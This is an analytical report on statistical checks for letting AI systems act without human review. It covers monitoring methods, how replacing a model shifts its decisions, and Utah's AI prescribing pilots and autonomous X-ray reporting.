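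Some operators instead train a classifier to spot "exceptions", inputs on which the model makes unusually large errors. Doku labelled the worst 5% of training errors as exceptions. The classifier could tell an exception from an ordinary prediction, when given one of each, about 71% of the time on the training data and 62% on later ratings. The drop was similar for new users and new movies. The share of predictions with errors large enough to count as exceptions also roughly tripled.

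Doku attributes this to the change in data, but a model usually fits its training ratings better than unseen ones, even from the same period. A held-out sample from that period would have separated the two causes. A similar classifier supplied the "predicted chance of a large error" in the table and did better than the counts. An error predictor that is less accurate on new data may therefore still help in choosing referrals, though its training accuracy overstates how much.

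### Comparing unlabelled new data with the test set

Labels for new inputs often arrive late or never, whereas confidence scores are available at once. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, use the scores to judge whether accuracy has dropped. Their method has four steps:

1. On labelled data from the original source, fit a simple model that estimates the chance that each prediction is right. Its inputs are 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as the highest probability and the margin over the runner-up.
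2. Compute these estimates for the labelled test set and for a batch of unlabelled new data.
3. Compare the two averages, starting from the presumption that accuracy on the new data is lower by more than a permitted margin.
4. Return "suitable" if the data are strong enough to reject that presumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

The presumption in step 3 works like the pessimist's rule, so a small batch can't pass merely by being small.

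One test used a classifier that identifies land use in satellite images. It was right on about 60% of images from the years it had trained on, but on 49% of those from 2017 and 34% of those from Africa in 2016 and 2017. Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 comparisons with the permitted margin set to zero. The filter approved none of the roughly 8,400 in which accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points, but it did approve a few with smaller drops. With that margin, it will also usually return "inconclusive" when accuracy hasn't changed, so an operator needs to allow some drop.

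The filter can also check each category separately. When online comments were grouped by the identity they mention, it was correct 93% of the time and wrongly approved only 0.2% of the unsuitable groups.

The method's guarantees hold only if the estimates from step 1 are as well calibrated on the new data as on the old. On the new satellite images, the estimates were often too high, but the verdicts were still mostly right because accuracy fell faster than the overestimation grew. The verdicts also depend on the choice of signals. Using only the spread of the classifier's raw scores, the method wrongly approved 81% of unsuitable new datasets, compared with 2% using all 12 signals together.

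A small labelled sample can correct the margin. Suppose the permitted drop is 3 points, and the estimates are accurate on the test set but 5 points too high on labelled new messages. The corrected margin is 3 − 5 = −2, so the estimate for the new data must be at least 2 points higher than the estimate for the test set to pass. The correction is only as precise as the labelled sample, so the test result depends heavily on that sample.

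The filter can't detect when the correct label for an input changes. If a company starts sending replacements for damaged goods instead of refunds, the model still labels "my parcel arrived broken" as "refund" with the same confidence, even though that label is now wrong. The company can find the error only by checking predictions against labels assigned after the change.

### A new model with the same accuracy

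Operators often replace a model with a smaller one after checking that accuracy holds up. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, tested this practice on image classifiers with half or most of their connections removed. The main replacements were "lottery tickets", sparse networks that match the full network's accuracy when trained from the same starting point. Kim set a confidence cutoff that referred the 10% of validation images on which the full model was least confident, then kept that cutoff for the replacement.

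Replacing the model changed between 7% and 10% of the decisions to accept or refer. In one case, 9.7% of decisions changed even though the new model was slightly more accurate than the original (97.9% against 97.5%). The two models disagreed about the label on only about 2.5% of images, so on at least 7% of images the decision changed while the label stayed the same.

Changing 8% of decisions is a lot for a system that refers a tenth of its inputs. If both models referred exactly 10% of images, 4% of all images would be referred only by the old model and another 4% only by the new one, so 40% of the referred images would be different. The referral rate would stay at 10%, so an operator watching only the workload would not notice the change.

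A replacement model can match the original's accuracy and still reverse its decisions, because accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability, while the cutoff depends on how high that probability is. If the probability of "refund" drops from 0.81 to 0.79, the label stays the same, but a cutoff of 0.80 now refers the input. Kim proves that a replacement could give the same label as the original on every input and still reverse any share of the decisions, from none to all.

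A second result limits how many decisions can change when a particular new model replaces the old one. The share of changed decisions is at most the share of inputs whose confidence is within some distance of the cutoff, plus the share whose confidence moved by more than that distance. For example, if 6% of inputs are within 0.02 of the cutoff and confidence moved by more than 0.02 on another 3%, at most 9% of decisions can change. Cutoffs are therefore most fragile where many inputs score close to them.

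Kim didn't retrain the full network as a comparison, so some of these changes may come with any retraining. Replacements that stayed closer to the original did better. In one test, removing connections in stages with gentle retraining changed only 3.2% of decisions. A changed decision also isn't necessarily a worse one. The study shows that the operator has to remeasure accuracy above the cutoff and perhaps choose a new cutoff.

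An operator can reuse the old labelled messages to test a new model, since the correct labels don't depend on the model. But if the categories are predicted classes, their membership changes with the model. A sample of messages that the old model classified as "refund" contains none that only the new model would classify that way, so the operator has to label some of those as well.

### What should trigger a re-check

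From these results, an operator could re-check a category in any of four situations:

- **The system changes.** A new model, prompt, confidence score or number of votes calls for a new approval before the system acts.
- **The certain share falls.** Refund messages were 2.6 points above their floor with a gap of 22 points, so in blanket use a 12-point fall in the certain share would use up the margin.
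- **The new data look harder.** An "inconclusive" verdict from the suitability filter on a large batch is a reason to label some of it.
- **Enough time has passed.** Scheduled checks are the only protection against changes in the right answers.

A wider gap between certain and uncertain inputs is a weaker trigger for reviewing an approval, because a change in the mix of inputs can widen the gap without the model getting worse on any type of input. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), on monitoring loan-risk models, notes that a change in the mix of cases can alter measures of how well a model separates them.

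### How many cases to label, and when to withdraw approval

For a category in blanket use with a 90% floor, 200 randomly chosen cases per check are a reasonable start. As in the original approval, 12 or fewer errors put the 95% lower bound above the floor, so the operator can renew. With 28 or more errors, the upper bound is below the floor and the operator should withdraw approval at once. Anything in between calls for more labels. These are the chances of each result:

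| True accuracy | Renew (0–12 errors) | Label more (13–27) | Withdraw (28 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% | 93% | 4% |
| 85% | under 0.1% | 32% | 68% |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

An operator who withdraws approval only on proof of failure would leave a category with 85% accuracy approved about a third of the time. One who withdraws it whenever renewal fails would suspend a category with 95% accuracy more than twice a year under monthly checks. The choice depends on how serious errors would be. If they would be serious, the system should refer the category's inputs for human review while people label more cases.

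Labels can take time to become reliable, for instance when customers report fraud weeks later. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) therefore bases automation on randomized audits whose labels have matured, and leaves all other cases to analysts.

### Why repeated looks need sequential methods

The table assumes a fixed sample that is checked once. Recalculating an ordinary bound after every new label can wrongly end or grant an approval. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid no matter how often someone checks them or when they stop.

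*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a related approach called testing by betting. A simple version for a 90% floor starts with a score of 1. Each error doubles the score, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 8/9. If true accuracy is exactly 90%, the score doesn't grow on average, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If accuracy is at least 90% throughout, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the operator can check the score after every label and withdraw approval if it reaches 20.

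If accuracy is 80%, this takes roughly 70 labels on average, far fewer than the 200 in the table. A smaller drop, to 85%, would take more than 700. With a smaller bet, multiplying by 1.5 for an error and 17/18 for a correct prediction, it would take about 250.

A long period of high accuracy can delay the alarm. After 100 labels at 95% accuracy, the score is typically below 0.001. If accuracy then dropped to 80%, the score would take about 170 more labels just to return to 1. To limit this delay, the operator can restart the test at planned times and divide the permitted error probability among the restarts.

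Running averages can be slow to reveal a drop in accuracy. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that compares a model's average error since deployment with its error on the original data. If a model has an error rate of 5% over its first 1,000 cases and 20% after that, its average error doesn't pass 10% until 500 cases after the increase.

### How referral distorts the next sample

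In selective use, people check and label only the uncertain inputs as part of their work. Suppose the refund category receives 1,000 messages, and reviewers check 200 of them and find the model right on 150. If the operator knows nothing else, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, depending on the other 800. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula for such bounds.

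That paper's remedy is to sample at random within each confidence level and weight each level's result by its share of all outputs. If the operator also audits 100 random messages from the 800 and finds 97 right, the weighted estimate is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 75% = 92.6%. Pooling the 300 labels without weights would give 82% and wrongly fail the category. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), reviewers also confirmed a smaller share of a language model's least confident decisions (35 of 40) than of those chosen at random from the rest (24 of 24).

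Weighting can't fix a sample that people chose using information the model doesn't have. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from heart tracings (ECGs) which patients would need a blocked artery treated. Only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test had labels. Among tested patients, the models ranked a treated patient above an untreated one 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked one who later had a major cardiac event above one who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

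The two sets of figures measure different outcomes, so they aren't directly comparable, but Schubert and colleagues explain how a ranking can reverse. Doctors test a patient with a normal-looking ECG only when something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, suggests disease. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore indicate higher risk. Customer service staff could create a similar bias by labelling only messages they find suspicious.

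A blocked category may get no new labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions where the outcome is known only for people the system accepts. A lender that stops lending to a category never learns who would have repaid, so it has no evidence for lifting the block even if the model has improved. It can gather evidence by accepting a small random share of applicants, at the cost of some bad loans.

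If people review the blocked inputs instead, labels keep arriving, but they help only if the model keeps running in the background and the operator saves its predictions. Someone also has to notice that the category is still blocked. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), which audits a tool that ranks job applications, recommends reporting when a fallback rule is active, because the way a system picks cases for labelling can keep the fallback active indefinitely. For a blocked category, the operator could display how long the block has lasted and how many usable labels have arrived since it began.

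## Prescribing pilots, autonomous X-ray reports and official acceptance rules

Utah can allow an AI system to prescribe medicines without a doctor's advance approval, under conditions that resemble the gate. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. At first, doctors review every prescription before it goes out. If the results are good enough, doctors review prescriptions afterwards, and later they review only a sample. The office publishes its agreements, so anyone can see which floors it has set and which it has left unspecified.

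### Legion Health's two floors

Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines that patients already take, such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the terms, physicians review each of the first 250 requests before it goes to the pharmacy, and their agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 requests after these go to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, they check a random sample every month.

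Since 245 out of 250 is exactly 98%, "more than 98%" allows at most 4 disagreements in the first stage. The second stage allows at most 9. If a system barely passes, the 95% lower confidence bound on its agreement is 96.4% after the first stage and 98.4% after the second, so neither result establishes that true agreement is above the stated floor. To establish this with 95% confidence, the state would have to allow at most 1 disagreement in the first stage and 4 in the second.

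These are the chances of passing each stage, if requests are independent:

| True agreement | First stage (at most 4 of 250) | Second stage (at most 9 of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | under 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

A system with 97% agreement has about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of passing both. Requests in the second stage go to pharmacies before a physician sees them, so a system that passed the first by luck would issue or refuse about 30 renewals wrongly, in the physicians' view, before the second ended. The state could limit these errors by counting disagreements as they arrive, since the tenth guarantees that the system fails. At 97% agreement, the tenth would come after about 333 requests on average.

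Both floors apply to all requests combined. If one antidepressant accounted for 10 of the first 250 requests, physicians could reject the AI's decision on 4 of those 10 and the system could still pass. The narrow list of medicines makes this risk smaller than it would be for a general-purpose system, but doesn't remove it.

Legion's terms include no gap limit, and cases are referred under fixed conditions instead of by a confidence score. The AI must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. This is selective use under rules anyone can read, but it works only if the AI notices the condition.

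### Doctronic: 250 patients, or 250 for each group of medicines?

Doctronic's pilot started in January 2026 and covers nearly 200 common medicines for conditions including asthma and high blood pressure. Published accounts disagree about how many cases physicians must review before the AI can act without waiting for their review. Drug Topics (2026) put it at the first 250 requests, while *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, put it at the first 250 renewals of each drug class.

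Part 3C of Schedule B in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* originally required advance review for "the first 250 patients processed through the system", with no division by medicine. The document is headed "draft", but the parties signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025. The office later amended these terms. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to the second phase separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group and the office has approved the move.

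(The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, whereas the signed agreement counts patients. A patient who renews four medicines counts once under the agreement and four times under the office's description.)

The amendment applies the check to each category instead of to the average. The agreement sorts its listed medicines into at least nine classes, one of which covers drugs that prevent blood clots. Suppose those drugs make up 4% of renewals. Under the old rule, about 10 of the first 250 renewals would involve one of them, and even if physicians approved all 10, the lower bound on agreement for that group would be 74%. Under the new rule, the group stays under full review until it has 250 renewals of its own. That would take about 6,250 renewals across all groups, and some groups may never reach 250.

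Even a separate check for each group can miss a medicine on which the system performs poorly. If the groups follow the classes in the agreement, "Inflammation/Pain" includes ibuprofen, asthma inhalers and a drug for lupus. The office has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It had been in the same class as the most common blood pressure medicines, so hundreds of easy blood pressure renewals could have qualified flecainide for the second phase.

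More important, 250 is a sample size, not a floor. Part 3C lists several measures, including how often the AI approves a renewal (in effect its coverage) and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no minimum for any of them and leaves the decision to the office. If the office applied Legion's first test to nine groups separately, a system with 97% agreement in every group would have a 71% chance of passing in at least one, so the office would need to correct for the number of groups.

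Accounts of the later phases also differ. Under Part 3C, physicians review after the fact every decision for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. If physicians would disagree with 5% of decisions, a full review of 1,000 decisions would find about 50 disagreements and a 10% sample about 5. At 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% monthly sample would contain 50 cases, and finding no disagreements among them would support only the claim that agreement is above 94%.

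### How the choice of reference changes Doctronic's results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to a physician, who agreed that this was necessary in 69% of them. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that physicians who disputed a renewal wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, while those who disputed an escalation thought the AI had been too cautious.

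Doctronic then sent the disputed renewals to a second physician. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the figure from 91% to 97%. The table compares the possible measures with two of Utah's floors that don't apply to Doctronic, the 95% floor for new prescriptions and Legion's first-stage floor.

| What counts as agreement | Rate | At least 95% | More than 98% |
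|---|---|---|---|
| The first physician approves the renewal | 91% | Fails | Fails |
| Either physician approves the renewal | 97% | Passes | Fails |
| The first physician agrees with the escalation | 69% | Fails | Fails |
| The first physician agrees with the decision, whichever it was | 85% | Fails | Fails |

The procedure behind the 97% figure could only raise agreement, because only the disputed cases got a second review. Requiring both physicians to approve would give at most 91%. The rule for combining reviewers can matter more than the AI. If two physicians each approved 91% of recommendations independently, at least one would approve 99% of them and both would approve 83%.

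That doesn't make 91% the right figure. A request for another lab result may reflect a physician's habits more than a mistake by the AI. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician usually thought the request unnecessary. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't establish this, because they include second opinions only on renewals that the first physician had questioned. A fair comparison would need two physicians to judge the same random sample of all cases without seeing each other's answers.

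The low agreement on escalations is the least worrying of these results. An unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time, while a wrong renewal can harm a patient, so "escalate" can have a much lower precision floor than "renew". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires companies to treat escalation as the system working correctly, and its data sheet on these results called overcaution "appropriate and welcome". One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more, but the adjusted system would need a new check.

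Precision also doesn't measure how many difficult cases the AI missed. Out of 100 requests, the first physician thought about 26 needed more attention than an immediate renewal. The AI had escalated 19 of these and recommended renewal for the other 6 or 7, so it caught about 75% of the cases that this physician thought needed review. If a renewal counts as correct when either physician approved it, the AI caught about 90%. The headline results include neither figure, though both matter for deciding whether the AI can work without advance review.

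The agreement rate also relies on the judgments of Doctronic's own physicians, who reviewed a small number of cases. The state has since started an independent review. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, a physician might also approve the renewal, which would count as agreement. A better test would have some patients speak to a physician who hasn't seen the AI's notes.

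Doctronic's application had cited better numbers from a different task. In a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Whether the AI met a 99% floor on these consultations would therefore depend on which match rate the operator chose to measure.

The severity of the disagreements is more reassuring, though the evidence is limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. But physicians were still approving every renewal, so the absence of incidents is little evidence of how the AI would have performed alone. Rare harms would also be hard to detect at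 this scale, since even 250 unsupervised renewals with no serious errors would be compatible with a serious error rate of 1.2%. An outside team that attacked the system also found possible weaknesses, although the office judged that the system's safeguards greatly limit the danger to ordinary users.

### What the physicians' groups objected to

In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its main medical argument was that a refill gives the physician a chance to reassess the patient and adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps. A patient who keeps renewing without that review may spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

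The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two agencies answered that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the AI has to ask about side effects, interactions and allergies, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. They invited the board to examine the agreement rates. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

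The reply is convincing about the first phase but less so about the later ones, when physicians would no longer check each renewal in advance. The American College of Physicians objected to this step in a joint letter to the board's chair, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is clear, independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and equitable. Independent validation would address the concern about Doctronic's physicians evaluating Doctronic's system.

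It wouldn't fully address the board's argument. Agreement with a physician who reviews a file measures whether the AI does what that physician would do with the file. The board is concerned that something is lost when nobody examines the patient, and that loss would show up in health outcomes over months, if at all. The state had planned to measure most outcomes in the later phases, after establishing safety.

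Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. Its original term ran to October 2026, and the office must decide on any extension.

### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported on October 6 that Utah had approved three more pilots that could eventually operate without human review. Two, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by October 8. In the third, from Nolla Health, an AI assesses acne from facial photographs and structured questions, then chooses from pre-approved creams and gels. Its agreed term runs to October 5, 2027, so the pilot is in its first months as of December 2026.

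There are two versions of Nolla's stages:

| | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | State's published answers on care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | One physician approves each prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| **Stage 2** | Daily review after the fact, for 500 patients | Weekly review after the fact |
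| **Stage 3** | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly review of at least 10% |

The state's version also sets a floor for leaving the first stage: a system must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and miss no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are conditions that rule out automatic treatment, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18. A first stage of 100 patients would be unlikely to provide hundreds of cases, so the two versions seem hard to reconcile.

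The difference affects how much evidence a pass provides. With 95 agreements out of 100, the lower bound on true agreement is about 90%, and a system with 92% true agreement would pass about 18% of the time. With 285 out of 300, the lower bound is about 92%. Nolla has reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, which is above the floor, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases and who judged them.

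Whether a limit of zero missed hard stops is stricter than 95% agreement depends on how many test patients had a hard stop. If 20 did and the system caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The rule also gets harder to pass as more of these patients are tested. A system that misses 1% of hard stops has an 18% chance of failing after 20 such patients and a 63% chance after 100. A company would therefore do best to test as few such patients as possible, unless the state also sets a minimum number.

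Nolla's rules treat the two physicians in the opposite way from Doctronic's 97% figure. Both must approve a prescription before it goes out, so the second opinion makes the check stricter. A critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and returns the system to full physician review. The operator doesn't have to wait for a sample to show that average agreement has dropped, which makes sense where one serious failure is enough reason to stop.

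The 95% floor covers all patients together, so the tool could meet it even if its results were worse on some skin tones. That is a real possibility because the tool grades acne from photographs.

### X-ray reports for confident normal results only

Some chest X-ray systems issue reports without a radiologist for only one predicted class, normal images, and only when the software is highly confident. They send every other image to a person. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained European certification for this use in 2022.

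In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, comparing the software's results with those of specialist chest radiologists. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%, and missed one of the 617 images with critical findings. It classified 120 of the 429 normal images, or 28%, as normal with high confidence.

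Those rates are recalls, but a hospital that receives an automatic "normal" report needs to know the precision of such reports. The software called 130 images normal, and 120 of them (92%) were. The system would therefore fail a 95% precision floor on this sample, even though it missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal images.

Most of that result comes from the mix of patients, since 72% of the images were abnormal. If only 10% had been abnormal and both recalls had stayed the same, 99.6% of the automatic reports would have been right, and they would have covered about 25% of all images instead of 8.5%. The same software could pass at a clinic that mostly screens healthy people and fail at a hospital with many sick patients. The recalls may also change if a site's abnormal cases are subtler.

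The hospitals' original reports had identified only 72% of the abnormal images and 93.5% of the critical ones. The software's higher figures don't show that it reads X-rays better than radiologists, because it reached them while declining to clear 309 of the 429 normal images. High recall for "abnormal" is easy to achieve for a system that calls most images abnormal, as it was for KinyaMed's approved model with critical messages. The software's caution does little harm here, because the radiologists would have read those images anyway.

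In a later study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues tested a different commercial product at several cutoffs. At cutoffs that caught at least 98% of images with relevant findings, the product could clear about a quarter to a half of the unremarkable ones. It missed critical findings no more often than the radiologists' reports did, but its mistakes were more serious on average. An accuracy floor counts all mistakes equally, so a hospital would also need a limit on critical ones.

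A gap limit would be a poor fit for this design, as it is for selective use in general.

### Official limits on gaps between groups

Some official rules limit gaps between groups of people. Two US examples are the Food and Drug Administration's 2025 proposal for pulse oximeters and the four-fifths rule for hiring. Neither compares inputs a system is certain about with inputs it is uncertain about, and neither is a general standard for AI.

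| Rule | Floor or accuracy limit | Gap limit | Groups or categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | None | All requests together |
| Doctronic, as amended | No number in the agreement | None | Groups of medications |
| Utah's care pathway pilots | At least 95% agreement, no missed hard stops | None | All patients together |
| Pulse oximeter draft | Limit on typical error | Limit on differences in average error | Skin tones |
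| Four-fifths rule | None | Lowest selection rate at least 80% of the highest | Race, sex or ethnic group |

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Many oximeters read too high on people with darker skin, which can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on how manufacturers should test for this. It proposed that a study include at least 150 people, up from 10 in the 2013 guidance, and that manufacturers record skin tone on a standard scale. The device would have to keep its overall error within a limit and show similar average errors across skin tones. FDA guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may use another method if it satisfies the law.

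This rule is the closest of these to the combined gate because it limits both the overall error and the gap between groups. If an oximeter reads 3 points too high on dark skin and correctly on light skin, a manufacturer could close the gap by making it read 3 points too high for everyone. The limit on overall error discourages that, just as an accuracy floor discourages levelling down in a classifier. The larger study matters as much as the limits, because with 10 participants a group might have only two people, too few for a meaningful comparison between groups.

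The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, below the threshold. Neither failing nor passing the test settles whether the employer discriminated illegally. The guidelines allow agencies to consider smaller differences that are statistically significant and to discount larger ones based on very few people. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended unequal effects, which this test is used to detect.

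The rule covers how often an employer selects people, not whether those selections are right. An employer who hired at random would usually pass with enough applicants, but could fail with few. If two groups each have 20 applicants and every applicant has a 50% chance of selection, the ratio of the groups' selection rates falls below four-fifths about 46% of the time.

Operators sometimes apply the 80% threshold to accuracy, where it works badly. A model that is right 95% of the time for one group and 76% for another has a ratio of exactly 0.8 and passes, although its error rate is almost five times as high for the second group. A ratio of error rates would be too strict at high accuracy, where 99.9% and 99.8% would fail because one group has twice the error rate. Operators can avoid both problems by requiring each group to meet an accuracy floor based on how much harm an error causes.
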